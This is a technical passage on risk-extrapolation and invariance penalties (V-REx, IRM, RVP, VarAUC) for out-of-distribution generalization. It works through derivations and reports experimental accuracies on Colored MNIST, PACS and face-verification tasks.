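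A network can also combine the two rules. If it follows colour on a random fraction $t$ of images and shape on the rest, the objective is

$$0.5-0.2\,t+0.0025\,\beta\,t^2,$$

which is lowest at $t=40/\beta$ when $\beta$ is above 40. At $\beta=80$ the best mixture still follows colour half the time, and reducing this to 1% takes a $\beta$ of 4,000. The cause is the squared gap in the penalty, which hardly changes once the gap is small.

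Krueger and colleagues trained neural networks on the images themselves, using cross-entropy as the loss, and obtained these accuracies:

| Method | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The V-REx experiments changed only the penalty and kept the settings that Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen by test accuracy. The results for V-REx and IRM therefore show what the penalties can achieve with settings chosen using test data, which a real user would not have. The 1.8-point difference between the two is also smaller than the 2.5-point standard deviation of the IRM results.

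Timing also matters: both methods worked best when Krueger and colleagues raised the penalty sharply after about 100 passes through the data. If they raised it before the network had learned useful features, the penalty pushed the network towards a constant output. If they waited until the network had begun to memorise its training images, all the losses were close to zero and the penalty had little effect. They suggest raising the penalty when the model starts to overfit its training environments, which requires no test data. However, they based this hypothesis on training runs on Colored MNIST and left testing it on another task to future work.

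### Gains under covariate shift

Equal risks can protect a model when only the mix of inputs changes. Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with a model that must guess an input's type without any information about it. Suppose missing a type A input gives a loss of 4 and missing a type B input gives a loss of 2. Type A makes up 50% of one training environment and 60% of the other. Always guessing A gives risks of 1.0 and 0.8, and both ERM and group DRO choose this strategy. If type A later disappears, the risk rises to 2. The only strategy with equal risks in training is to guess A two-thirds of the time. Its risk is 4/3 for any mix, and no other strategy has a lower worst-case risk.

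To test whether V-REx could handle covariate shift and a spurious feature together, Krueger and colleagues made three variants of Colored MNIST. The first varied how often digits 0–4 appeared, the second varied the frequency of particular digits, and the third varied the frequency of each of two versions of red and green. Colour remained a spurious feature in all three. V-REx outperformed IRM on every variant.

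They also tried 340 random combinations of settings at each level of imbalance, in case the original settings were bad for IRM. At one strong level of imbalance in each variant, IRM never beat chance, while V-REx beat it in 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials. V-REx did better here, but most settings failed for it too, and a user without test data would have to find one of the few that worked.

In another experiment, simulated robots received noisy readings of their state and a noise-free copy of part of that state. The copy was useful in training, but it was multiplied by 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other and 3 at test time. Agents trained with risk extrapolation outperformed those trained with IRM or ERM on both tasks, averaged over ten runs.

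### When equal risks identify the causes

Krueger and colleagues prove that equal risks can lead a model to predict $Y$ from its causes under three assumptions. The inputs must include every direct cause of $Y$. The environments must come from interventions on the inputs, which do not change how $Y$ depends on its causes. $Y$ must also be equally hard to predict from its causes at every input, a condition called homoskedasticity.

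The linear theorem in "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)" uses squared error and assumes that, for each input variable, there are three environments in which interventions fix that variable at a different value. Any linear predictor with the same risk in all of these environments must have the true causal coefficients.

To see why, suppose some coefficients are wrong. Take a variable $X_j$ whose coefficient is off by $\delta$ and which influences no other variable with a wrong coefficient. Fixing $X_j$ at $x$ makes the prediction error $\delta x$ plus terms that do not depend on $x$, so the risk is quadratic in $x$. A quadratic can take the same value at no more than two points, so three different settings of $X_j$ cannot all give the same risk unless $\delta=0$.

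Ten input variables would need 30 such environments. A more general theorem covers any predictor, linear or not, but requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs. Nobody could collect the infinitely many environments this requires, so Krueger and colleagues offer the theorem as insight into the link between risk and causation.

The equal-noise assumption is needed because an intervention can move the data towards inputs for which $Y$ is harder to predict. Even a perfect causal model would then have a higher risk in that environment, and V-REx would penalise it.

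### Failure when the noise differs

The linear example used for IRM, in which $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, shows how heavily V-REx can penalise a causal predictor. The causal predictor uses $X_1$ alone and has risks of 10 and 20 because the noise variance $\sigma^2$ differs between the environments. The variance of these risks is 25, so V-REx adds $25\beta$ to the predictor's objective.

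For any linear predictor $aX_1+bX_2$, the risk is

$$\sigma^2\big[(a+b-1)^2+(b-1)^2\big]+b^2.$$

This is the same for both values of $\sigma^2$ only if the bracket is zero, which requires $b=1$ and $a=0$. The only linear predictor with equal risks therefore uses $X_2$ alone, and its risk is 1 in each environment. ERM already gives $X_2$ a coefficient of 0.9375, and a very strong V-REx penalty raises it to 1, so the model depends entirely on the variable it should ignore. IRMv1 avoids this problem because the causal predictor's gradient is zero in both environments.

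Krueger and colleagues derive the same result for a general version of this example. Equal risks lead to the causal predictor if only the noise in $X_2$ changes between environments, and to the anticausal predictor if only the noise in $Y$ changes. Their simulations were consistent with this. IRM and risk extrapolation both recovered the true weights almost exactly when the noise in the effects changed. When the noise in $Y$ changed, the squared error in the weights on the effects was 0.10 for IRM and 19.2 for risk extrapolation in the simplest version of the task.

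A natural fix is to subtract from each environment's risk a baseline for how hard that environment is. Krueger and colleagues tried using the variance of $Y$ as this baseline, but it did not solve the problem and made the results worse when the noise in $Y$ was constant. In the linear example, the variance of $Y$ is 20 in one environment and 40 in the other, so the causal predictor's adjusted risks still differ, at −10 and −20. Subtracting the noise variance would make them equal, but it is usually unknown in advance.

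For classification, this means V-REx can't distinguish a hospital where the model performs poorly from one where the labels are less reliable. In the second case, the easiest way to equalise the risks is to make the model worse at the hospital with more reliable labels.

### Spurious features with equal risks

V-REx can also miss a spurious feature if relying on it gives the same risk in every environment. For example, Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, trained linear classifiers, known as probes, to read concepts from a language model's internal activations, including whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. One environment had simple sentences, and the other had sentences with a relative clause. In training, 95% of singular subjects appeared in simple sentences and 95% of plural subjects appeared in sentences with a relative clause. The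 researchers reversed these proportions at test time.

A probe could ignore the subject and detect only the type of sentence. With equal numbers of singular and plural subjects, it would be wrong on 5% of examples in each training environment. The variance of its risks would be zero, so V-REx would not penalise it, even though it would be wrong on 95% of the test examples.

The measured gains from V-REx were small and uneven, as this calculation would suggest. On the reversed data, V-REx raised accuracy over ordinary logistic regression from 19.2% to 22.3% at one layer of GPT-2 and from 31.3% to 41.5% at the next, but lowered it from 9.2% to 8.7% on Gemma-2B. All six accuracies are worse than guessing. A method that Karlekar and colleagues designed to separate what the environments share from what is specific to each reached 84.5%, 82.6% and 68.5% in the same three cases, so the activations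 did contain the right information. Before using V-REx, it is therefore worth checking whether the suspected spurious feature predicts the label better in some environments than in others.

### Penalising the standard deviation

Xie, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Variance Penalization*, change the penalty from the variance to the standard deviation $s$ of the risks:

$$\min_\theta\ \bar R(\theta)+\lambda\, s(\theta).$$

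This small change gives the method, RVP for short, a direct worst-case interpretation. MM-REx sets a lower limit on each weight. If the weights may instead take any values that sum to 1 and stay within a fixed distance of equal weighting, the worst choice shifts each weight in proportion to how far its environment's risk is from the mean. The resulting risk is exactly $\bar R+\lambda s$, where $\lambda$ is proportional to the allowed distance.

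Xie and colleagues also prove that, for any given model and dataset, some value of $\lambda$ makes the RVP objective equal to the MM-REx objective, and they describe the two methods as equivalent. With two environments, the same $\lambda$ works for every model, but with more than two, it can depend on the model. For example, risks of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4 have the same standard deviation as risks of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, so RVP adds the same penalty to both. MM-REx adds an amount to the mean that depends on how far the worst risk exceeds the mean, which is 0.2 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

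The standard deviation also behaves differently from the variance near zero. In the coloured digits example, a model that follows colour on a fraction $t$ of images has a mean error of $0.25-0.1t$ and a standard deviation of $0.05t$. Both are linear in $t$, so RVP uses colour on every image when $\lambda$ is below 2 and on none when it is above 2. V-REx reduces the use of colour only gradually as $\lambda$ grows, because its penalty is proportional to $t^2$.

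Xie and colleagues propose a rule for choosing $\lambda$ that requires no test data. If the $n$ training environments are a random sample from a larger population of environments, the RVP objective for a fixed model and large $n$ is an upper confidence limit on the average risk in that population. A 97.5% limit requires $\lambda=1.96/\sqrt n$, which is 1.13 for three environments. The large-sample approximation is doubtful with three environments, and the limit applies to the average risk of a new environment, not the worst. For the two environments of Colored MNIST, the rule gives 1.39, which is too small to stop the model using colour, according to the calculation above.

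They tested this choice on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object. After training on three of the styles, they measured accuracy on all four and recorded the lowest. RVP scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than ERM, depending on the style left out, while the standard deviations across runs ranged from 0.6 to 2.4 points. On a second dataset, made up of photographs from four sources, RVP did not consistently improve on ERM. These figures are the best that each method reached at any point during training, and identifying that point requires test data.

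The PACS results suggest that penalties on risk are less sensitive to their strength than the IRM penalty is. Raising the strength from 1 to 100 lowered average accuracy by about 3 points for both V-REx and RVP and by 16 points for IRM, although the same strength may not be equivalent across methods.

Another experiment shows that equal risks alone do not make a model learn the shape of the digits. Xie and colleagues trained networks on Colored MNIST to have nearly equal but deliberately high risks in both environments. The best accuracy was almost the same when the digits carried no information about the label, which indicates that the networks were using only colour. The objective must therefore also include the ordinary loss.

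### Extrapolating the IRM penalty

Yoshida and Slavakis apply the same ideas to IRM in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, starting from a weakness of IRMv1. They prove that, if the loss is reasonably smooth, any model with low enough training risk also has a small gradient penalty in every environment. A large network that fits its training data using spurious features can therefore incur only a small penalty.

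MM-REx relies on risk being linear in the data distribution. The IRMv1 penalty is not, because it averages the gradient over an environment and then squares it. Yoshida and Slavakis reverse the order, squaring each example's gradient before averaging:

$$J_e(\Phi)=\mathbb{E}_e\Big[\big|\nabla_{w\mid w=1}\,\ell(w\,\Phi(x),y)\big|^2\Big].$$

This is linear in the data distribution and never smaller than the original penalty. The method has two versions: mm-IRMv1 penalises the worst affine combination of the $J_e$, as MM-REx does with risks, and v-IRMv1 penalises the sum of the $J_e$ plus a multiple of their variance.

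Squaring first also stops errors on different examples from cancelling, which was a central problem with IRMv1, but ordinary noise now adds to the penalty. In the linear example, with half the squared error as the loss, the causal predictor $X_1$ has no IRMv1 penalty, but its $J_e$ is $\sigma^4$, or 100 and 400 in the two environments. For $X_2$ alone, $J_e$ is $2\sigma^2+3$, or 23 and 43. Both the sum and the variance of $J_e$ are therefore lower for the wrong variable, so the new penalty is sensitive to unequal noise in a way that IRMv1 was not.

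The simulations in the paper avoid this problem by keeping the noise in $Y$ constant. They use five causes and five effects of $Y$, each with a true causal weight of 1 or 0, and two training environments that become more alike from one test to the next. With moderately similar environments, the squared error in the causal weights fell from 0.80 with IRMv1 to 0.50 with v-IRMv1 and 0.22 with mm-IRMv1. With the most similar pair, the errors were 1.42, 1.15 and 1.01. Setting every causal weight to zero would give an error of 1, so extrapolation reduced the error but could not make up for environments that barely differed.

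On images, Yoshida and Slavakis trained a larger network, ResNet-18, and obtained these test accuracies:

| Dataset | ERM | IRMv1 | v-IRMv1 | mm-IRMv1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 30.9 | 64.7 | 68.1 | 66.8 |
| Coloured clothing images | 28.4 | 74.3 | 74.8 | 73.5 |
| PACS | 76.7 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 72.7 |
| VLCS (photographs from four sources) | 57.7 | 58.4 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| Average | 48.4 | 68.2 | 69.3 | 68.0 |

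The variance version, v-IRMv1, gained 3.4 points over IRMv1 on Colored MNIST and at most half a point on the other datasets. Yoshida and Slavakis selected models using data from the test environment on both coloured datasets. On PACS and VLCS, they selected models using only training environments, and the differences between v-IRMv1, IRMv1 and ERM were within the variation across three runs.

The worst-case version (mm-IRMv1) did better than the variance version (v-IRMv1) in the simulations but worse on average with ResNet-18. Yoshida and Slavakis attribute this to abrupt changes in the gradient whenever a different environment becomes the worst. Results from a much smaller network support this explanation, since it reached 67.0% on Colored MNIST with mm-IRMv1 and 65.9% with v-IRMv1. Krueger and colleagues had given a similar reason for preferring V-REx to MM-REx.

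## Building environments by sampling a few classes at a time

IRM and V-REx need environments to compare. When a dataset has no recorded environments, Slavutsky and Benjamini build them from the class labels alone by repeatedly drawing a few classes at random. They motivate the method with a small mathematical model in which ERM fails even though only the mix of classes changes.

### Two types of class

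In the model, each item is a list of numbers called features. Each class has a centre, and its items scatter around that centre with variance $\nu_z$ in every feature. The centres themselves scatter around zero, with variances that depend on the type of class:

| Features | How many | Variance of type 1 centres | Variance of type 2 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | $d_0$ | $\nu_0$ | $\nu_0$ |
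| Favouring type 1 | $d_1$ | $\nu^+$ | $\nu^-$ |
| Favouring type 2 | $d_2$ | $\nu^-$ | $\nu^+$ |

The variances satisfy $\nu^-<\nu_z\le\nu_0<\nu^+$. A feature separates classes well when the class centres are spread widely relative to the items within a class. The shared features therefore work fairly well for every class, while each remaining feature works very well for one type of class and badly for the other. Well over half of the training classes, a fraction $\rho$, are type 1, and most of the later classes are type 2.

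In their simulations, Slavutsky and Benjamini set $\nu_z=\nu_0=1$, $\nu^+=2$ and $\nu^-=0.1$. On any one feature, the difference between two items of the same class has a variance of 2. For items from different classes, the variances of the two class centres add to this. On a feature that favours type 1, the total variance $v$ is 6 for two type 1 classes, 4.1 for one class of each type and 2.2 for two type 2 classes. Because 2.2 is so close to 2, a pair of items from different type 2 classes looks almost the same on this feature as a pair from the same class.

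If the model uses only one feature, the AUC for each kind of different-class pair is $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{v/2}$. When 90% of classes are type 1, about 81% of different-class pairs compare two type 1 classes, 18% are mixed and 1% compare two type 2 classes. Averaging with these weights, and with the reversed weights for a population that is 90% type 2, gives:

| Feature used | AUC, 90% type 1 | AUC, 90% type 2 |
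|---|---|---|
| Favours type 1 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Shared | 0.608 | 0.608 |
| Favours type 2 | 0.534 | 0.655 |

The best single feature on the training mix favours type 1, and after the shift it is barely better than guessing. The shared feature is slightly worse in training, but the shift does not affect it.

### What ERM learns in this model

A real model can combine features, so Slavutsky and Benjamini analyse a representation that multiplies each feature by its own weight. They use squared distances and remove the cut-off from the contrastive loss, so it penalises different-class pairs for being either closer or farther apart than the margin. Their Proposition 1 gives a condition under which the representation with the lowest expected training loss puts at least as much total squared weight on the features favouring type 1 as on those favouring type 2. The condition is that $(d_2+2)/(d_1+2)$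 lies between two bounds that depend on $\rho$ and the variances.

This happens because ERM minimises an average in which 81% of the different-class pairs compare two type 1 classes, so it gains most from features that separate those classes. Better separation of type 2 classes would noticeably improve only 1% of the different-class pairs, and mixed pairs gain equally from either group of features.

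Slavutsky and Benjamini summarise their condition as the two groups of features being similar in number, but with the variances above and $\rho=0.9$, equal numbers fall outside the bounds. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and ERM still has the same preference in this case. With five shared features, ten of each other kind and a margin of 1, minimising the expected loss gives squared weights per feature of 0.0095 for those favouring type 1, 0.0086 for the shared ones and 0.0020 for those favouring type 2. ERM therefore uses the shared features but gives little weight to those favouring type 2, which later classes need most.

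Slavutsky and Benjamini point out that a robust representation in this model relies on the shared features. Equal weights on the other two groups of features would also treat the two types alike, because swapping the types only swaps the groups. In both cases, training needs a signal that the types differ, and the average loss on the training mix provides very little.

### The sampling procedure

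Ordinary training draws pairs of items at random from all $N_c$ training classes. Hierarchical sampling draws classes first and pairs second:

1. Draw $k$ classes at random without replacement, where $k$ is much smaller than $N_c$.
2. For each class drawn, pick $r$ same-class pairs of its items.
3. For each class drawn, pick $r$ different-class pairs, each joining one of its items to an item from another class in the subset.
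4. Treat the resulting $2rk$ pairs as one environment, and repeat until there are $n$ environments.
5. Compute the average loss and the balancing penalty, update the network, and draw new subsets for the next update.

The simulations used 68 environments of two classes each, with five pairs of each kind per class. Each environment had 20 pairs, so each update used 1,360. The last step can use the penalty from IRM, V-REx or VarAUC.

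Sampling in this way concentrates rare pairs in a few environments, where a poor result is visible, but does not make them more common overall. If the classes have equal numbers of items, a different-class pair chosen through a random subset is as likely to compare two type 2 classes as one chosen directly from the whole dataset (1% in the example above). Without a penalty, the expected loss is the same as before, so sampling alone is a useful baseline in experiments.

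### A case with six classes

Slavutsky and Benjamini illustrate the procedure with six classes, A to F, of which D and F belong to the minority type. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six:

| Minority classes in the subset | Number of subsets | Minority share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 |
| One | 12 | 1/3 |
| Both | 4 | 2/3 |

In one subset out of five, the overall minority is the majority. This doesn't require knowing that D and F have anything in common.

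The mix of types also determines which pairs the environment contains. Because the labels "same" and "different" still apply when every class is new, Slavutsky and Benjamini can treat verification as ordinary binary classification of pairs, to which the existing penalties apply. The distribution of pairs given their label, $p(x_{ij}\mid y_{ij})$, varies between environments. In the subset of B, D and F, two-thirds of the same-class pairs show a minority class, and on average one-third of the different-class pairs compare two minority classes. The subset of A, C and E has no pairs of either kind. The labels stay evenly split, because each class contributes $r$ same-class pairs and $r$ different-class pairs.

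The case $k=2$ shows how balancing losses across these environments could protect against an unknown mix. Each environment has two majority classes, one class of each type, or two minority classes. In a large population with a minority share of $q$, the expected loss on evenly split labels is a weighted average of the expected losses in these three cases, with weights $(1-q)^2$, $2q(1-q)$ and $q^2$. If the three losses are equal, the expected loss does not change with $q$. The shift requires no extrapolation because every later mix reweights cases that already occur in training.

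### Why the subsets must be small

Hierarchical sampling draws every subset from the same distribution, so Arjovsky and colleagues' warning about random subsets also applies here. The method relies on the subsets being small enough to differ by chance.

If a share $\rho$ of the classes has some attribute, the share in a random subset of $k$ classes has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\rho(1-\rho)}{k}\cdot\frac{N_c-k}{N_c-1}}.$$

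For an attribute shared by 10% of a large number of classes, the standard deviation of its share in a sample is 21 percentage points with $k=2$ and 3 points with $k=100$. The formula applies to every attribute of the classes, including those nobody has identified. Each draw changes the mix of hair colours, ages and face shapes together, and many draws produce a range of proportions for each.

A later paper, *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025), applies the same idea to individual examples instead of classes. Slavutsky and Blei describe it as the inverse of the bootstrap, a statistical method, because it relies on the unusual random resamples that differ from the original data, while the bootstrap relies on resamples that resemble it. They divide the data into bins and assume that every bin that occurs in the later data also occurs in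 training. Then, for any chosen degree of closeness and any probability below 1, there is a subset size and a number of subsets for which at least one subset is that close to the later distribution with at least that probability.

This result guarantees that a good match exists, but it can require an enormous number of draws. In their image tests, Slavutsky and Blei reversed a 90:10 split between training and testing, for example from 90% clean images to 90% corrupted ones. If 10% of the training images are corrupted, a random subset of ten has nine or more corrupted images about once in 110 million draws. The result also does not identify which subset is the good match, so Slavutsky and Blei use the variance penalty from V-REx to train for even performance across all the subsets. Their method had the highest accuracy in all six image tests, but it also adjusts the model's prior assumptions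 about the network's weights to each new input, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of sampling.

### How many environments are enough

Slavutsky and Benjamini set a more modest target for the number of environments. For any attribute value shared by at least a fraction $\rho_{\min}$ of the training classes, they require at least one subset to contain two classes with that value. Otherwise, no different-class pair in that update would compare two such classes, and the update would not train the network to tell them apart. The user chooses $\rho_{\min}$ without knowing which attribute will shift or how common it is.

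A subset misses the target if it contains no class with the attribute value or exactly one. Write $M=\rho_{\min}N_c$ for the number of classes with the value, and suppose this is a whole number. The probabilities of the two cases are

$$\phi_0=\frac{\binom{N_c-M}{k}}{\binom{N_c}{k}},\qquad \phi_1=\frac{M\binom{N_c-M}{k-1}}{\binom{N_c}{k}}.$$

The numerator of $\phi_1$ counts the ways to choose one class with the value and fill the other $k-1$ places with classes that lack it. All $n$ subsets miss the target with probability $(\phi_0+\phi_1)^n$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\alpha$ gives

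$$n\approx\frac{\log\alpha}{\log(\phi_0+\phi_1)}.$$

For the six classes with $k=3$, $\phi_0=4/20$ and $\phi_1=12/20$, so a subset misses with probability 0.8. At least an even chance of success therefore requires four subsets (about 3.1 before rounding up).

When there are many classes, drawing one hardly changes the proportions among the rest, and the probability of a miss simplifies to

$$\phi_0+\phi_1\approx(1-\rho_{\min})^k+k\,\rho_{\min}(1-\rho_{\min})^{k-1}.$$

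With $\rho_{\min}=0.1$, this gives:

| Classes per subset, $k$ | Chance that a subset has at least two minority classes | Subsets for 50% confidence | Subsets for 95% confidence | Standard deviation of the minority share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 69 | 298 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 24 | 105 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 8.1% | 8 | 35 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 26.4% | 2 | 10 | 0.09 |

The 68 subsets in the simulations correspond to the first row at 50% confidence, which is the chance that a single update includes such a pair. Training draws new subsets for each update, so the chance that at least one of ten updates includes such a pair is 99.9%.

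The number of subsets needed is much more sensitive to how rare the attribute is. With $k=2$, both classes in a subset are minority classes with probability of about $\rho_{\min}^2$, so halving the minority share roughly quadruples the number of subsets needed. For an even chance of drawing at least one such pair, a share of 5% needs 277 subsets and a share of 1% needs about 6,900. In one of the simulations, the number of subsets was based on a share of 10%, but the true share was 5%. At that share, with many classes, 68 subsets would include such a pair in only about 16% of updates. In an experiment by Slavutsky and Benjamini on photographs of faces, 5% of the training classes were blond and each update had 150 environments of two people, so the chance of at least one blond pair per update was about 31%.

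Datasets with few classes also need more subsets. If 10 of 100 classes are minority classes, 76 random pairs are needed for an even chance that at least one pair contains only minority classes. With the same proportion of minority classes in a very large set, 69 pairs are enough. The smaller set needs more because drawing one minority class leaves only nine among the remaining 99 classes.

### Choosing the size of the subsets

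Larger subsets reach the target with less sampling. Eight subsets of five use 40 classes per update, while 69 subsets of two use 138. But this is partly because the target is less demanding for larger subsets. When a subset of five has at least two minority classes, it has exactly two about nine times out of ten. Only one in ten of its different-class pairs then compares two minority classes, whereas all of them do in a subset of two minority classes.

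This dilution weakens a variance penalty. Suppose the model has a higher loss on pairs drawn from two different minority classes than on all other different-class pairs, and an equal loss on all same-class pairs. The variance of the expected losses across environments is then proportional to the variance of the share of these difficult pairs. With a minority share of 10%, the variance of the share of difficult pairs is 0.0099 for $k=2$ and 0.0015 for $k=5$, so the same weakness in the model produces a penalty more than six times as large with the smaller subsets. As $k$ approaches the total number of classes, the environments approach the same mix of classes, and the differences in expected loss that the penalty is meant to reduce disappear.

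A drawback of very small subsets is that they differ by chance in more than the attribute of interest. With $k=2$, two people who happen to look alike make a difficult environment whatever their hair colour, because there are no other people to average this out. A measurement from ten same-class and ten different-class pairs is also noisy. Part of the variance across environments therefore comes from which individuals and images were sampled, and part from a real weakness on one type of class. Using more pairs per class reduces the noise from the choice of images, but not the differences between individuals.

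Slavutsky and Benjamini used two classes per environment, the smallest possible number, in their simulations and in their two experiments on real images, one with faces and one with butterflies. Their results therefore don't show whether a moderately larger $k$ would do better.

### What sampling cannot supply

Sampling cannot create an attribute value that is absent from training, which is why the bins in Slavutsky and Blei's result must cover the later data. A very rare value helps only slightly more. If just two people in the dataset have red hair, every environment with two red-haired people contains the same two. The network can learn to tell those two apart without learning anything useful about other red-haired people.

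Sampling classes is also an indirect way to vary conditions that differ within a class. If everyone in the dataset has nine photographs from an old camera and one from a new camera, every subset of people has the same 9:1 ratio, and the ratio in the sampled pairs varies only by chance. This limit follows from the problem Slavutsky and Benjamini set out to solve, in which only the mix of people changes. Slavutsky and Blei instead sample individual examples, which can vary the share of each camera directly.

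Attributes that always occur together are harder to deal with. If every dark-haired person in the dataset wears glasses and nobody else does, each environment has equal shares of dark hair and glasses. A model that uses glasses to tell dark-haired people apart could fail on those without glasses but do equally well in every environment, so drawing more environments would not reveal the problem.

A strong but imperfect association between two attributes makes the informative subsets rare. Suppose 10% of people have dark hair and 90% of them wear glasses. People with dark hair and no glasses then make up 1% of the classes. To have an even chance of drawing two of them together, we need about 6,900 random subsets of two, a hundred times as many as for any two dark-haired people. Slavutsky and Benjamini tested shifts in a single attribute with two values and left correlated attributes to future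 work. They suggest that building environments to use such correlations, instead of sampling subsets purely at random, might help.

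## How VarAUC penalises the variance of performance

VarAUC compares a smooth version of the AUC across environments, each formed from a random subset of classes. V-REx would compare the average contrastive loss, which Slavutsky and Benjamini argue is a poor measure of how well a representation separates classes.

### Why the loss is a poor gauge

In their experiments, the distance between two items depends only on the angle between their representations:

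$$d_g(z_i,z_j)=\tfrac12\big(1-\cos\angle(g(z_i),g(z_j))\big).$$

The distance runs from 0 for the same direction to 1 for opposite directions. The margin of 0.5 corresponds to a right angle, so a pair from different classes adds to the loss only if the angle between them is less than 90 degrees.

Most randomly chosen pairs from different classes are easy. *Sampling Matters in Deep Embedding Learning* (2017) states that random sampling yields only examples that induce no loss, and a later review, *Does Negative Sampling Matter?* (2024), notes that most such pairs already satisfy the margin. The loss then depends mainly on how tightly each class clusters. Slavutsky and Benjamini observe that performance levels off early in training while the distances still vary considerably.

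Suppose an environment has ten same-class pairs at distance 0.35 and ten different-class pairs at 0.6. The AUC is 1 and the mean loss is 0.061. If one different-class pair moves to 0.3, the AUC falls to 0.9 but the loss rises only to 0.063. If all the same-class pairs move to 0.4 instead, the AUC stays at 1 but the loss rises to 0.080, an increase more than nine times as large as in the first case.

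Four smaller environments, each with two pairs of each kind, show what this means for a penalty on differences:

| Environment | Same-class distances | Different-class distances | Mean loss | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.3, 0.4 | 0.025 | 1 |
| B | 0.1, 0.2 | 0.8, 0.9 | 0.0125 | 1 |
| C | 0.1, 0.35 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.043 | 0.75 |
| D | 0.2, 0.25 | 0.3, 0.327 | 0.043 | 1 |

V-REx would penalise the difference between environments A and B, even though the model orders every pair correctly in both. It would apply almost no penalty for C and D, although the model gets a quarter of the comparisons wrong in C and none in D.

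Training could also focus on difficult pairs to make the loss more informative, but different-class pairs that are very close give noisy gradients, as both papers on sampling point out. Slavutsky and Benjamini cite this noise as a reason to balance performance directly.

### From AUC to a trainable penalty

In the AUC, each comparison of a same-class pair with a different-class pair scores 0 or 1, so a small change in the network's weights usually leaves the AUC exactly as it was, and its gradient is zero. Slavutsky and Benjamini replace the jump from 0 to 1 with a sigmoid curve. Write $D_l^1$ for the same-class pairs in environment $S_l$, $D_l^0$ for the different-class pairs and $d_p$ for the distance of pair $p$. The soft AUC is

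$$\hat A_l=\frac{1}{|D_l^1|\,|D_l^0|}\sum_{p\in D_l^1}\ \sum_{q\in D_l^0}\sigma_\beta(d_q-d_p),\qquad \sigma_\beta(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta t}}.$$

A tie scores ½, and the score approaches 1 as the different-class pair moves farther away than the same-class pair. The sharpness $\beta$ sets how quickly this happens. VarAUC is then

$$R_{\text{VarAUC}}=\mathrm{Var}(\hat A_1,\dots,\hat A_n).$$

One training update works as follows:

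1. Draw $n$ environments by hierarchical sampling, with $r$ pairs of each kind for each of $k$ classes.
2. Pass the items through the network and compute the distance of every pair.
3. In each environment, compute the average contrastive loss $\bar\ell_l$ over its $2rk$ pairs and the soft AUC over its $(rk)^2$ comparisons.
4. Compute the variance of the $n$ soft AUCs.
5. Change the weights by a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$:

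$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\frac1n\sum_{l=1}^n\bar\ell_l+\lambda R_{\text{VarAUC}}\Big).$$

An update in the simulations used 6,800 comparisons. These need no extra passes through the network, because they reuse the distances from step 2.

As with V-REx, the gradient of the penalty favours the environments where the model does worse. The difference is in how it acts on them. V-REx only changes the weights on the gradients of the existing losses, so it never moves a different-class pair that has cleared the margin. The derivative of VarAUC with respect to the distance of a different-class pair $q$ in environment $l$ is

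$$\frac{2}{n}\big(\hat A_l-\bar A\big)\cdot\frac{1}{|D_l^1||D_l^0|}\sum_{p\in D_l^1}\beta\,\sigma_\beta(d_q-d_p)\big(1-\sigma_\beta(d_q-d_p)\big),$$

where $\bar A$ is the mean soft AUC. In an environment below the mean this is negative, so a gradient step pushes the pair apart. Suppose a same-class pair lies at 0.6 and a different-class pair at 0.55. The contrastive loss pulls the same-class pair together but ignores the other, which is past the margin. VarAUC acts on both, because their order is wrong.

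In an environment whose soft AUC is above the mean, the signs reverse and the penalty lowers the soft AUC. The ordinary loss has to counteract this. It also has to prevent a useless solution in which every pair lies at the same distance, which would make every soft AUC ½ and the variance zero.

### Distance returns through the approximation

The soft AUC depends on the size of the gaps between distances as well as their order. For the four environments above, it takes these values:

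| Environment | AUC | Soft AUC, $\beta=10$ | Soft AUC, $\beta=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| B | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| D | 1 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

At a sharpness of 10, VarAUC would penalise the difference between A and B, which is the mistake it should avoid. It would also treat D as worse than C, although D has the perfect ordering. This is partly reasonable, because the gaps in D are so small that slightly different images could reverse the order, but it means VarAUC is no longer comparing AUCs.

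When all the gaps are small compared with $1/\beta$, the sigmoid is nearly a straight line and

$$\hat A_l\approx\tfrac12+\tfrac{\beta}{4}\big(\bar d_l^{\,0}-\bar d_l^{\,1}\big),$$

where $\bar d_l^{\,0}$ and $\bar d_l^{\,1}$ are the mean distances of different-class and same-class pairs. In this range VarAUC penalises the variance of a difference between average distances.

A larger $\beta$ follows the ordering more closely but weakens the training signal from serious mistakes. If a different-class pair is closer than a same-class pair by 0.2, the slope of the sigmoid is about 1 at $\beta=10$ but about two ten-millionths at $\beta=100$, where the penalty would do almost nothing to correct the mistake. With a Euclidean distance, the network could change the effective sharpness by scaling all its representations. The angle-based distance prevents this, so the choice of $\beta$ matters more.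 Slavutsky and Benjamini's table of settings does not list $\beta$.

*AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence* (2026) relies on an earlier proof that the sigmoid is consistent with AUC, meaning that the best possible ranking under the sigmoid is also best under the AUC. That result concerns maximising an average, and it does not imply that two environments with equal soft AUCs have equal AUCs.

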